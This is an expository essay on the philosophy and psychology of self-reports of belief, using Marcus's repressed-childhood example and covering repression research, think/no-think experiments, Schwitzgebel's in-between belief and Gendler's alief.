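# Self-reports of beliefs that the believer cannot fully access

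## Beliefs, self-reports and access

A self-report of belief is someone's statement of what they believe. Pollsters, doctors and courts rely on self-reports, as people do in ordinary conversation, because usually nobody else is better placed to know what a person believes. Self-reports are less reliable when a person holds a belief but cannot bring it to mind. Philosophers and psychologists discuss such cases as self-deception, unconscious belief and repression, which is the motivated exclusion of a painful belief or memory from consciousness. More recently, researchers have raised similar questions about language models, since they also produce statements about their own internal states.

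In *Precis of Belief, Inference, and the Self-Conscious Mind*, the philosopher Eric Marcus imagines himself as a man who believes that his childhood was traumatically miserable. Thinking of it hurts, and over the years the man has repressed the belief. When someone asks whether he has had a happy life, he insists that he has. He also believes that people who suffered trauma in childhood should seek counselling, but he never puts the two beliefs together to conclude that he might benefit from counselling himself.

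The example raises two questions. Can the belief that his childhood was miserable still be a reason for him to, say, see a counsellor while he cannot bring it to mind? And how reliable is he when he tells others what he believes about his childhood?

Marcus stipulates that the man still has the belief he repressed. But Marcus acknowledges in *To Believe is to Know that You Believe* that some philosophers, including Alfred Mele, resist the idea that self-deceived people really believe the unpleasant truth. If they are right about this man, he has no hidden belief to ask about.

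### Belief, judgement and avowal

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be the case. This sense doesn't imply doubt, as the word does in "I believe the shop is open, but check", and believing something doesn't require reflecting on it. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk.

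Most of what people believe is not on their minds at any given moment. Harry, in another of the encyclopedia's examples, thinks that plaid ties are hideous, though the thought seldom crosses his mind. He has a standing belief: one that he holds whether or not he is thinking about it. When he catches sight of a plaid tie and thinks "hideous", he makes a judgement, the conscious act of taking something to be true at a given moment. The judgement lasts a second or two and the standing belief may last for decades. (Many philosophers call standing beliefs "dispositional" and use "occurrent belief" for something close to judgement.)

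A standing belief also differs from a readiness to form one. Marcus illustrates this distinction, which he takes from Robert Audi, in *Replies to Leite, Shaw, and Campbell*. A man getting dressed in a windowless apartment has no idea that it is raining outside, but he will believe it as soon as he steps out. If a distracted man who already believed it was raining walked out, the rain would only remind him of what he believed. Marcus's man with the miserable childhood is meant to resemble the distracted man, in that he already has the belief and doesn't need evidence to form it.

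A self-report is any statement that an agent makes about its own mental or internal state, such as "I am tired" or "I believe that my childhood was happy". The man's answer that he has had a happy life is explicitly about his life, not his present state of mind, but listeners still take it as showing what he believes. Marcus points out that a speaker can express the same view by saying "I believe that p" or simply "p", where p is any claim. The longer wording makes explicit that the view is the speaker's own.

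An avowal is a self-report that a person makes directly, without inferring it from their own behaviour. A woman who has seen the forecast can say that she believes it will rain without first checking whether she has packed an umbrella. After some months of therapy, a man might say, "I change the subject whenever my parents come up, and I never look at the old photographs, so I suppose I must believe my childhood was bad." His self-report is quite possibly true, but it is not an avowal, because he inferred his belief from his behaviour, as an attentive friend might have.

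Marcus uses "avowal" more strictly. For him, to avow a belief is to say *knowledgeably* that one holds it, so a false avowal is impossible by definition. The question of how often avowals are right therefore applies only to the wider sense, in which they can be mistaken.

### Two accounts of what a belief is

Philosophers disagree about what a standing belief consists in while its holder is thinking of other things. Representationalists hold that the mind stores something with the content of the belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and forgets about snails for several days, then remembers the fact while watching a video about molluscs with their daughter and tells her. On their view, Kai's memory stored a representation of the fact, which caused the remark when the video made it relevant. Jerry Fodor thought of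 these representations as sentences in an inner "language of thought", while other philosophers compare them to maps.

A stored representation is a belief only if it is suited to the uses characteristic of belief, such as drawing conclusions and deciding how to achieve one's goals. A person does not need to store everything they believe separately. For example, someone who has stored the fact that there are eight planets can easily derive that there are fewer than nine.

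Dispositionalists hold that believing something is having a certain pattern of dispositions. A person who believes that it is raining tends to say so when asked, to take an umbrella if they want to stay dry, and to show surprise if the street turns out to be dry. Early versions of this account counted only outward behaviour, so they had difficulty explaining the beliefs of people who keep their opinions to themselves, such as a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges wrong. Later versions also count private reactions, including the disapproval he feels and the words he says only in his head.

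A thought experiment shows the appeal of the dispositional account. An alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what goes on inside his head, yet it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares belief, on this view, to a personality trait such as extraversion, which a person can have without any single inner state that makes them extraverted.

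A representationalist will ask whether a representation that Marcus's man cannot call up when asked is still available enough in other ways to count as a belief. A dispositionalist will ask how much of the belief's usual pattern of dispositions he still has. He is not prone to say that his childhood was miserable or to conclude that he needs help, but he may still dread family visits or feel a flash of anger when a colleague praises strict parents. Marcus describes belief as an ability to say what one believes. On his account, repression masks this ability, much as packing masks a glass's fragility by keeping it from breaking.

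### Degrees of access

A belief is accessible if its holder can bring it to mind and state it when the question arises. Access comes in degrees. Most people can give their own address at once but need a minute, or an old class photograph, to recall the name of a teacher they had at seven. Some beliefs may surface only in a long conversation with someone who asks the right questions. Marcus describes a continuum "from the easily recallable to the deeply repressed" and adds that people cannot recall even all of their unrepressed beliefs at will.

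Beliefs differ in why they are hard to access, as well as in how hard. The teacher's name is slow to come because the memory has faded or the right cue is missing, while the man's belief stays out of mind because being aware of it would hurt. Robert Lockie (2003) insists on this difference in his discussion of psychoanalysis. He regards the "dynamic" unconscious as essential to psychoanalysis, and as much more than the unconscious that just means "not conscious", which almost every area of modern psychology employs. The difference could matter to anyone asking the questions, because a better cue should help with the teacher's name, whereas a pointed question about the man's parents might only make him more insistent.

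Information can also influence people's performance after they can no longer access it. Suppose someone memorises a list of word pairs, such as "bird" with "truck", and two weeks later consciously remembers almost none of them. If they then learn the forgotten pairs more easily the second time, psychologists credit them with implicit memory. They probably no longer believe anything about the list, so such an effect alone is poor evidence for an inaccessible belief.

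Finding out that one holds a belief is also different from having access to it. Marcus discusses a kind of patient, described by the philosopher Adam Leite, who believes at bottom that she is worthless and unlovable but recognises that her spouse loves her. She knows that she has this belief and that it is false. On Marcus's reading, she has still not brought it to mind, because that would mean seeing the world from its perspective, which rules out interpreting her spouse's behaviour as loving. Leite instead describes such patients as consciously experiencing the incoherence. The disagreement is partly about what "bringing to mind" requires. For Marcus, the patient must see the belief as true, not merely recognise it as hers.

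### What one believes and why one believes it

A person can have good access to a belief but very poor access to its causes. The best-known evidence comes from 1970s studies by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson and their co-authors, reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010). In one, they asked people in a suburban shopping centre why they had chosen a particular pair of stockings. The stockings' position had influenced the choice, but the shoppers seemed unaware of this and denied it when the researchers suggested it. In another, participants rated supposed job applicants for flexibility and did not realise how much their ratings depended on having heard that an applicant had spilled coffee during the interview.

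Participants' explanations closely resembled those that outside observers proposed. The researchers inferred that people explain their own choices much as they explain other people's, using everyday theories about what usually motivates people.

Nisbett and Wilson drew this conclusion about causes, but they thought people could know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty". A shopper who gave the wrong explanation for preferring one pair of stockings could still be right that she preferred it. Nisbett appears more sceptical about attitudes too in a 1980 book with Lee Ross. Even if sound, the stockings experiment does not by itself discredit a person's statement of *what* they believe.

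Marcus's man denies a belief that he holds. He is presumably ignorant of a cause as well, since he does not know what makes him so insistent about his happy life. One failure can occur without the other. After successful therapy, he might readily say that his childhood was miserable and still not know why he had buried the thought.

### Three senses of "reason"

Whether the belief can be a reason for the man depends on what "a reason" means. Suppose he has a sister who grew up in the same house and remembers it clearly.

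A possessed reason is a consideration that bears on what a particular person should believe or do, given their own perspective. The sister knows that her childhood was traumatic, so she has a reason to see a counsellor. If she had been too young to remember the trauma and nobody had told her about it, it would still have counted in favour of counselling, but she would not have possessed that reason.

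A motivating reason is the consideration on which a person actually bases a belief or action. If the sister books an appointment because she thinks a childhood like hers warrants help, her childhood is her motivating reason. If she books it only to please her husband, her childhood is still a reason she has, but she doesn't act on it.

A mere cause explains behaviour without being a consideration the person acts on. Suppose the sister turns down a job in her home town. She thinks only about salary and rent, but her childhood misery makes everything about the place look worse to her. Her childhood then helps explain why she refused, but it is not her reason for refusing.

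A repressed belief could easily be a cause in this last sense. For example, it could make a man short-tempered at family dinners without his knowing why. Philosophers dispute whether it can be more than a cause, and the dispute begins with what it takes to possess a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), philosophers who limit reasons to what falls within a person's perspective disagree about whether the person must know the fact, be in a position to know it, or reasonably believe it. Errol Lord (2013), who holds that being rational is responding correctly to the reasons one possesses, requires that the person be in a position to know the fact and meet a further condition about their dispositions.

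It is unclear whether a man who has repressed his belief that his childhood was miserable is in a position to know that it was. He lived through it and, by stipulation, still holds the belief, so he is closer to the fact than any outsider. Yet his sister's friends, if she has told them about it, could tell him more about his childhood misery than he could tell them.

The idea of having a reason is itself open to dispute. Schroeder (2007), in *Having reasons*, describes a common view on which someone has a reason when there is a reason for them to do something and, separately, that reason is in their "possession or grasp". He argues that this view is false. If he is right, it would be a mistake to assume that there is a reason for the man to act and then ask, as a separate question, whether he possesses it.

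### Why people take the believer's word

People ordinarily accept what others say about their own beliefs, and they have grounds for doing so. Many philosophers count assertion among the typical effects of belief, meaning that a person who believes something will typically say it when conditions favour sincere expression. People also seem to need no evidence to report their own beliefs. A woman can say that she believes the bridge is closed with an authority that her neighbour lacks about her belief. Philosophers have often thought that knowledge of one's own beliefs is more direct and more secure than knowledge gained through the senses.

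Conversation reflects this authority. If someone says "I believe the bridge is closed", the natural challenge is "What makes you think so?", which is a question about the bridge. "Why do you think you believe that?" sounds odd. Marcus remarks that if someone answered him with the second question, he would conclude that they had misunderstood him or suspected him of dishonesty. When people doubt an avowal, they mostly doubt the speaker's sincerity, suspecting, for example, that the speaker is lying or being polite.

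The man with the miserable childhood is not lying. On a view that Marcus attributes to Richard Moran, a speaker is sincere if she says what she takes herself to believe, and the man does this. Marcus uses "honest" for a stricter standard, under which nobody can honestly assert a claim they do not believe. An answer that meets one standard usually meets the other, which is why listeners can treat a sincere answer as an accurate report of what the speaker believes.

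In the example, the man can sincerely deny a belief he holds because repression keeps it out of his mind. Urging him to be frank therefore achieves nothing, since he already is, and a search for signs of deceit may find none. The example gives no reason to doubt his reports of other beliefs, such as whether he believes that the shops are open, and the problem may well be limited to beliefs that are painful to him. But he may give both kinds of report with the same confidence, and someone who has only his words to go on cannot tell which reports repression has distorted.

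## How a belief can be held and yet be out of reach

A wine glass wrapped in foam can survive a fall that would normally shatter it, but it is still fragile. Fragility is a disposition, a standing tendency to break when struck, and the foam prevents the break without changing the glass. Philosophers say a disposition is masked when it remains but something blocks its display.

We can't define fragility simply as breaking when struck, because masking can keep a fragile thing from breaking, as the wrapping does for the glass. The usual remedy is to say that fragile things break when struck, other things being equal. Even respectable claims in the physical sciences often hold only with this proviso, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

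A glass can also lose its fragility. Suppose a manufacturer toughens one glass until it can fall on a stone floor unharmed, then wraps it and an ordinary glass separately in foam. Dropping the parcels won't show which glass is which, because the foam protects both, but dropping the glasses unwrapped will.

Beliefs can be masked or lost too. Two men might both say they had happy childhoods. One is Marcus's man, who still believes his childhood was miserable but has repressed the belief. The other gave up the same belief about his own childhood when an aunt persuaded him that he was remembering one bad year. To tell them apart, one would remove whatever blocks the belief and see whether it returns without new evidence. Once Marcus's man can bear to think about his childhood, he may say it was miserable. If he has learned nothing new about it, he probably believed this all along. The second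 man would need a reason to change his mind again, such as an old diary.

This test is harder to run on a person than on a glass, because the way a question is asked can affect the answer. In *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, Frise (2018) reviews research showing that what people recall depends partly on how someone questions them. They tend to include details from a leading question in what they recall. If a therapist asks the man whether his father used to hit him, and he then "remembers" a beating, the question may have given him a new belief instead of uncovering an old one. Questions that supply no details are safer. People who picture the setting of an event, or go through it in several different orders, can recall a notable amount that had seemed lost.

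A belief that fails to return may still be held, because the questioner may have removed the wrong obstacle or too little of the right one. Schiller also argues, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, that someone can believe something without being disposed to judge it true. If that is right, a belief could survive even where no judgement is being masked.

### Believing and being ready to believe

The condition about new evidence is needed to separate a dispositional belief from a mere disposition to believe, a distinction Audi drew in 1994. In the street, Marcus's distracted man and the man who hasn't yet looked outside will both immediately think that it is raining, so their reactions there don't distinguish them. If they are asked about the weather indoors, the distracted man will answer that it is raining, while the other will say that he doesn't know.

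Frise discusses a similar example from Alvin Goldman. A train passenger has woken from a nap but hasn't opened his eyes. He would form many beliefs about the landscape if he opened them, but he doesn't have those beliefs yet. Philosophers who treat belief as a set of dispositions exclude such cases by counting only dispositions that don't depend on new information from the senses.

That restriction doesn't cover conclusions that a person could reach just by thinking. For example, someone who knows there are eight planets may not believe that the number of planets is a cube until she works it out. One proposal is that people believe whatever they can swiftly derive from their explicit beliefs, but swiftness is a matter of degree, so this gives no sharp boundary. Marcus's man can't easily conclude that he might benefit from counselling while his belief about his childhood is repressed, so he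 is at most disposed to believe that he might.

Audi's distinction assumes that people store beliefs. Frise argues that they don't if, as representationalists hold, a belief is a stored representation. His first argument is that memory rarely keeps content unchanged. It reduces incoming information, usually to the gist, and merges it with what is already there. Later processing and recall alter it again. His second argument is that memory doesn't store a person's endorsement of that content. Someone may have a memory trace of beer in the fridge because she saw it there or because she once imagined it. Her mind works out which only when she recalls it, using clues such as the amount of detail. On this view, recall produces the belief, and until then even the distracted man is only disposed to believe that it is raining.

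Frise still wants to distinguish the distracted man from the man who hasn't looked outside, and proposes a looser sense in which people "have" beliefs they aren't thinking of. The person must be disposed to believe the thing, disposed to think they believed it before, and not disposed to think their latest attitude to it was something else. The distracted man meets all three conditions, but the other man doesn't, because the rain would be news to him. Marcus's man is an awkward case, because he would say he has always thought his childhood was happy. He therefore fails the third condition and doesn't have the repressed belief even in the looser sense, at least until the repression lifts.

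This is a problem mainly for representationalists. Frise accepts that if a belief is a pattern of dispositions, people can have beliefs they aren't thinking about, and he doesn't take a side between the two accounts. His first argument also seems weaker for a belief like "my childhood was miserable", because it is already a gist.

### Five ways of being out of reach

Beliefs can fail to come to mind for quite different reasons, and in some cases there is no longer a belief to find.

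| | Why it does not come to mind | Does the person still believe it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Attention is elsewhere | Yes | A question or a reminder |
| Failed recall | The right cue is missing | Yes | A better cue, or another try later |
| Forgetting | The memory has gone | No | Learning it again |
| Repression | Thinking of it hurts | Yes, if repression works as its defenders claim | Making the thought bearable |
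| Never accessible | It was never in a form the person could state | Disputed | Inference from behaviour or tests |

Failed recall is hard to tell from forgetting at the time, because the person can't report the memory in either case. Erdelyi reports in *The unified theory of repression* (2006) that conscious memory can fade over time but can also increase, an effect called hypermnesia. A woman who can't name her old teacher today may remember the name next week without anyone telling her. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that she has forgotten it.

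The last row covers states that many philosophers call subdoxastic and don't count as beliefs, such as a speaker's tacit grasp of a grammatical rule. It may also cover patterns for which the mind stores nothing specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, although none of its instructions specifies this. If a person's habit arose that way, they wouldn't find the matching belief by searching their memory.

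### Freud's two senses of "unconscious"

*“Unconscious” as “Mental and Not Conscious”* (Wakefield, 2018) distinguishes two senses in which Freud used "unconscious". The descriptive sense covers any mental state its owner isn't aware of at that moment, such as the distracted man's belief about the rain. The dynamic sense covers only repressed states. These states tend toward consciousness, but a defensive force holds them back.

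Erdelyi recounts the case of an early patient of Freud's who had trouble breast-feeding her baby. Freud thought she both wanted to breast-feed and did not want to. In his account, she kept her reluctance out of consciousness because awareness of it would have been painful, but it still interfered with her efforts as a "counter-will". She was astonished that she was so powerless despite her determination.

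According to Freud, repression keeps an idea from becoming conscious but doesn't destroy it. But Wakefield points out that an idea doesn't necessarily survive unconsciously just because someone has pushed it out of mind. It might have been destroyed, it might have left behind only a physical tendency to have certain conscious thoughts later, or it might continue as a conscious state split off from the person's other conscious states.

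Wakefield also argues that Freud's case for unconscious mental states is independent of repression. Anyone who talks of repressed states already assumes that mental states can be unconscious, so Freud needed separate grounds for that assumption. His teacher Franz Brentano had warned against attacking an established doctrine with disputed evidence, and the nature of hysteria was disputed in Freud's day. Freud supported the general point with evidence from memory, problem-solving and slips of the tongue. Someone who rejects the theory of repression can therefore still accept that most of what people believe is descriptively unconscious.

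### Erdelyi on the mechanism and its use

Erdelyi separates the mechanism of repression from its purpose. The mechanism is whatever makes some material less accessible to consciousness. Repression counts as a defence only when its purpose is to protect the person from distress. He traces the idea to the philosopher Johann Herbart, who wrote in the 1820s that consciousness has limited room, so being aware of one idea shuts out another. Freud added the idea that repression defends against pain, which was not part of Herbart's account.

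Many textbooks say that repression is unconscious and suppression is its conscious counterpart. Erdelyi blames this on Freud's daughter Anna, who drew the distinction in a 1936 book. Erdelyi argues that Freud himself used the two words interchangeably. For example, Freud wrote that the patient known as the Rat Man had repressed his original intention by praying, which is a conscious act.

On Erdelyi's view, the man in Marcus's example could have begun by deliberately thinking of something else whenever his parents came to mind. His denial today might still be sincere if the belief no longer comes to him when someone asks.

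Repression can also be partial. Freud noticed patients who could recite the facts of a painful event at length but seemed out of touch with their feelings about it. Such a patient could accurately report that he believes his childhood was miserable. His report would mislead listeners only if they used his calm to judge how much his childhood had affected him.

### Krickel's step-by-step model

Repression can sound paradoxical because, to turn away from a painful thought, a person has to recognise it as the one to avoid, which seems to require having it in mind. In *A psychological “how-possibly” model of repression*, the philosopher Beate Krickel (2024) tries to dissolve this paradox by describing how repression could work, without claiming that it does work that way. Her example is a woman who is in love with her best friend's partner.

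1. The woman sees the partner, feels attracted to him and recognises the feeling. It conflicts with her wish to be a good friend, so she feels guilt or shame.
2. The guilt is unpleasant, and her attention jumps to something else, such as a project at work. She doesn't decide to do this. It is an impulse, like looking away from something disgusting.
3. With her attention on the project, she stops having thoughts about the attraction. She no longer notices the conflict, and the guilt subsides.
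4. The same sequence repeats whenever she meets him or thinks of him.
5. Repetition turns the sequence into a habit. The attraction now sets off the guilt and the shift of attention automatically, before she has had any thought about what she feels.
6. She still feels something when he enters the room, but can't attend to it for long enough to identify it. If someone asks, she gives an explanation that suits her picture of herself.

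The paradox disappears because the woman recognises the feeling at first but doesn't need to once the habit has formed. Krickel adds that the steps aren't inevitable, since some people reflect on the guilt, realise where it comes from and find another way to cope.

The model is about feelings, however, and Marcus's man has repressed a belief. Krickel's earlier version of the account, *Are the States Underlying Implicit Biases Unconscious?* (2018), lists beliefs and memories among the things that people repress, but there too the mechanism works on feelings. One could extend it to the man by supposing that thoughts of his childhood bring on grief, that the grief diverts his attention, and that in time any question about his parents diverts it too. That would explain why the belief doesn't come to mind, but it wouldn't fully explain why he insists on the opposite. Perhaps he takes his lack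 of bad memories as a sign that nothing bad happened.

Some evidence suggests that attention can restore access. Krickel discusses a study by Hahn and colleagues (2014) of implicit attitudes, the likes and dislikes that psychologists infer from reaction times. Participants looked closely at pictures of people from different social groups, concentrated on their gut feelings and predicted their own scores on a reaction-time test quite accurately. Yet in another study, 14 of 32 people said that their results on such a test had shocked them. Krickel concludes that people can become aware of these reactions but usually aren't. Ordinary inattention would explain that just as well as a painful conflict would. Krickel also says that, to her knowledge, nobody has investigated whether a feeling can come to trigger a shift of attention automatically, as her fifth step requires.

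### The think/no-think experiments

Suppression is easier to study than repression because an experimenter can ask participants to do it. In 2001, Anderson and Green published the first experiments using the think/no-think procedure. Participants learn a list of word pairs. The experimenter then shows them one word from a pair and signals them either to think of its partner or to keep the partner out of mind. Some pairs do not appear in this phase. Afterwards, the experimenter tests how many partner words the participants can recall.

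Participants forget more of the words they tried not to think of than of the words they were told to think of. This could be because thinking of a word is practice at recalling it. But Krickel reports that participants also forget the avoided words significantly more often than words from pairs left out of the middle phase, which they neither practised nor avoided, so lack of practice alone doesn't explain the result. The effect tends to be modest, and some laboratories have failed to reproduce it.

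A 2004 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues points to a possible mechanism. According to Erdelyi, they found that activity in prefrontal areas associated with control inhibits the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and that accessible memory declines as a result.

Anderson and Green also suggested how deliberate suppression might become something more like repression. If thinking of something else becomes a habit, the inhibition might continue without any intention to avoid the memory. This resembles Krickel's fifth step, but it is a conjecture about what happens after the kind of deliberate suppression that Anderson and Green studied.

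### From word pairs to painful beliefs

Erdelyi thinks that laboratory work like this bears directly on repression. He hypothesizes that the mechanism is the same whether or not a person uses it for defence, so psychologists can study it with harmless material. This is a reasonable starting point, because if people couldn't make even a word harder to recall by avoiding it, it would be hard to believe that they do so with childhood memories.

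But the participants in the experiments are very different from Marcus's man. They know what they are avoiding and why, whereas he doesn't know that he is avoiding anything. They also fail to produce a word, which is different from denying something they believe. A participant who insisted that "bird" had never been on the list would be a closer parallel.

A belief about one's childhood also has many more connections than a word on a list. A dozen things might remind the man of it in a week, from a school photograph to a colleague's story about her father, and the belief would stay out of reach only if every one of them failed to bring it to mind. Forgetting in these experiments doesn't show by itself that the lost word can still be recovered. Erdelyi has other evidence for that, including hypermnesia and the finding that material people can't consciously recall often still affects their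 performance. This evidence makes masking plausible for some lost memories but, as with relearned word pairs, not necessarily for beliefs.

Krickel mentions research that comes closer to emotional conflict. Participants said whatever came to mind in response to a series of words, and later tried to recall their responses. They were worse at recalling responses connected to an inner conflict, which Axmacher and colleagues (2010) attribute to repression. Krickel suggests that a shift of attention may have interfered with storing those responses as well as with recalling them. To the extent that it interfered with storage, the participants had less to recall, and we can learn little from the result about beliefs that people hold but can't reach.

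Sceptics think it is time to give up the idea of repression. The psychologist James Uleman wrote in 2005 that the psychoanalytic unconscious is widely seen as a scientific failure, because researchers can't easily observe, measure or manipulate its main components. David Holmes reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1974 and 1990 and suggested abandoning repression because experiments had not confirmed it. Kevin Lynch (2014) goes further and takes research on thought suppression as evidence *against* repression.

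Erdelyi replies that none of the experiments Holmes reviewed tested whether the process was unconscious, although Holmes's own definition of repression requires it to be. This weakens Holmes's reviews as evidence against repression, but it isn't evidence for repression. Questionnaires used to identify "repressors" (people who report little anxiety while their bodies show high arousal) also can't show that anyone represses unconsciously. When Davidson and MacGregor reviewed measures of defence mechanisms in 1998, they found none that could show this.

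Erdelyi's other answer is to drop the requirement that repression be unconscious. He says this leaves no controversy, because everyone accepts that people push thoughts away. A sceptic can agree and still doubt that a belief could survive intact for years while its holder, like Marcus's man, sincerely denies it. No experiment described here has shown that happening.

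## What someone believes when their words and conduct disagree

The man in Marcus's example is wrong about his own mind only if he believes that his childhood was miserable. Marcus can stipulate that he does, but a friend or a therapist would have to judge from what the man says and does. When a person's words and conduct disagree, philosophers differ over which shows what the person believes. Some doubt that there is always a fact about what the person believes. If there is no such fact, a self-report can't be false.

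The self-report "I believe that p" is a different claim from p. Someone who says "I believe the shop is open" speaks truly if she believes it, even if the shop closed an hour ago.

### Three cases

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a white professor called Juliet in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling and argues for it sincerely. But when she looks round a new class, the black students never look bright to her. A good essay from one of them surprises her more than an equally good essay from a white student would, and the bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

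The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) quotes a newspaper report of a woman who clutched the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other. A typical visitor trembles on the walkway even while sincerely saying that it is safe.

Ben, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, reads an email saying that the bridge he takes to work will be shut for a month. He realises at once that he needs another route, but he still sets off towards the bridge on each of the next two mornings.

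None of the three is lying, and we don't have to suppose that any of them has repressed anything. Ben, for example, remembers the email as soon as he sees the bridge. All three can bring to mind what they claim to believe, which makes their cases simpler than that of Marcus's man, but it is still hard to say whether they believe it.

### Intellectualism

Intellectualists hold that people believe what they sincerely say and consciously judge. On this view, Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent, the visitor believes she is safe, and Ben believes the bridge is closed, so all three report their beliefs correctly.

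Jack Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, rejects the view but sets out a good argument for it. A belief has to be more intelligent than a reflex, so it should respond to evidence and combine with other beliefs to produce conclusions. Helton notes in *The Revisability View of Belief* that philosophers widely accept some form of the first condition. Sincere judgements seem to meet both conditions better than automatic reactions do. The visitor bases what she says about the walkway on what the staff tell her, but she keeps trembling despite their reassurances.

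Marley-Payne replies that sincere judgements meet these conditions only some of the time. A teenager may ignore his parents' warning about the job market but accept the same warning from his friends. A meat-eater may shrug off every description of a slaughterhouse but change his mind when he visits one. People also don't always put their beliefs together. Most can spell "deny" but get stuck when asked for a four-letter word ending in E-N-Y.

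But automatic responses can be quite intelligent. A baseball fielder who couldn't say where the ball will land still runs to the right place by adjusting to its flight. In the 2006 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer set up a winning shot over several strokes, taking account of his opponent's speed and position too quickly for conscious deliberation. Even Ben's habit of driving to the closed bridge may give way after a few trips.

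These examples remove a reason for intellectualism without showing that it is false. An intellectualist could still argue, as Aaron Zimmerman does, that it would be out of place to call someone like Ben ignorant or to try to persuade him that the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel answers that Ben can reasonably scold himself for stupidly thinking the bridge was open, and that we can reasonably blame Juliet for her assumptions about her students.

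### Belief as what guides conduct

David Hunter takes nearly the opposite view. According to Schwitzgebel, he holds that to believe something is to treat the world as if it were true, and that people can have beliefs they themselves judge to be false. If Juliet treats her black students as less intelligent, she believes they are less intelligent, and her report is false.

This view is appealing because we use talk of belief to predict how people will act. Juliet's students want to know how she will treat them, and she spends little of her life debating racial equality. Schwitzgebel is partly sympathetic. If he had to choose, he would rather say that she has the racist belief than the egalitarian one.

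But Juliet's considered judgement also guides her conduct. Openly racist remarks shock her. The philosopher Keith Frankish points out in a commentary on Marley-Payne's paper that she might also campaign for fair grading rules and follow them herself. Schwitzgebel adds that nobody says "I believe that black people are less intelligent, but that belief is false." His point seems weaker, because Leite's patient, who knows that she believes she is worthless and that the belief is false, could say something very similar.

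Marley-Payne proposes counting any sufficiently sophisticated state that guides action as a belief. Frankish concludes that Juliet then has two contradictory beliefs, one that influences her when she consciously recalls it and another that operates by default. He suggests that they can coexist because they belong to largely separate systems of reasoning. On this account, her report is true but omits the belief her students most need to know about.

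Marley-Payne thinks that two systems are too few, since snap judgements, mental images and considered opinions can all conflict with one another. He says instead that people believe things relative to a task. For the purpose of answering questions, Ben believes that the bridge is closed, but for the purpose of driving he does not. This describes Ben well enough, but people who say "I believe that p" don't mention a task, and listeners usually assume that the belief will carry over to other tasks.

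Darrell Rowbottom suggests instead that people's beliefs can shift with context, so that Ben loses confidence that the bridge is closed once he is behind the wheel. Schwitzgebel objects that this does not settle what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither race nor students. She can also have both attitudes at once, for example when she undervalues a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

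### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel thinks it is a mistake to insist on a yes or no answer to whether Juliet believes what she says. He compares her to a computer that is stable except just after a print job. He can call it stable if his son wants to play games on it during a flight, but not if a friend wants to print her dissertation on it. To describe it carefully, he would say when it crashes, without calling it stable or unstable.

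He treats belief the same way. As a dispositionalist, he thinks someone can have many of the dispositions that make up a belief and lack many others, and that no sharp line separates having enough of them from having too few. Juliet is in between, so it isn't quite right to say she believes in racial equality or to say she doesn't. Her report is neither true nor false. A reader who wants every statement to be true or false can count it as false, but then has to say that "Juliet believes the races are unequal" is false too.

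Schwitzgebel says that the Skywalk visitor, unlike Juliet, does believe what she says, which is that the floor will hold, because only a narrow range of her reactions conflicts with that belief. She trembles, but she doesn't draw the conclusions that someone who expected the glass to break would draw. Juliet's conflicting reactions extend to her judgements about how clever particular people are.

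Ben is in between believing and not believing that the bridge is closed, although Schwitzgebel holds that he *knows* it the whole time. On his account, knowing is a capacity and believing is a tendency, and Ben is able to use the information but doesn't reliably tend to. Most epistemologists would object that nobody can know something without believing it. Schwitzgebel also allows that Ben may fully believe it for a moment, when he reads the email and all his dispositions fit the belief. If so, "I believe the bridge is closed" could be true when Ben says it over breakfast but no longer quite true when he starts the car.

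Schwitzgebel's main argument against intellectualism is practical. If believing in equality took no more than sincerely judging that people are equal, we could too easily think ourselves free of prejudice. He uses himself as an example. He says that family matters more to him than work, but he leaves home early, returns late and takes more pleasure in his rising prestige than in his son's successes at school. He answers "kind of" when asked whether he really believes that family matters more.

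He also thinks an in-between account of self-deception is about right. If that account applies to the man in Marcus's example, then the man neither fully believes that his childhood was happy nor fully believes that it was miserable, and his report would be misleading but not false.

### Alief

Gendler agrees with intellectualists about what people believe, but adds another kind of state to explain their conduct. The visitor believes that the walkway is safe. She says so, would bet on it, reasons from it and has walked out onto the walkway. But she also "alieves" something like "Really high up, long long way down. Not a safe place to be!" An alief consists of a linked representation (here, the look of a cliff edge), feeling (fear) and readiness to move (backwards). *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (Gendler, 2008) describes it more simply as an inborn or habitual tendency to respond in a particular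 way to how things appear.

Gendler argues that more familiar explanations fail. The visitor isn't gambling on a small risk, since nobody with even slight doubts would step onto the glass. She hasn't forgotten that it is solid, or she would do something more drastic than hesitate. Gendler once borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home. While thanking him and explaining this, she rummaged in her bag for the wallet to put the money in, even though she was fully aware at that moment that it was at home.

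Mandelbaum (2012), in *Against Alief*, objects with a dilemma. Either an alief can represent something as being the case, or it only links ideas, feelings and movements. If it can represent something this way, it is hard to tell from a belief, because beliefs also come with feelings and a readiness to act. Someone who believed there was a tiger in the bed would be afraid and ready to run.

If an alief only links ideas, it explains too little. In an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues, people watched a researcher fill two bottles with sugar, and then put a "sodium cyanide" label on one of the bottles themselves. They were then more reluctant to drink sugar water made from that bottle. Gendler describes the content of their alief as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid". Mandelbaum asks what they are supposed to avoid. Linked ideas of cyanide and danger don't specify which glass to avoid, and a state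 that represented *this glass* as dangerous would look very much like a belief.

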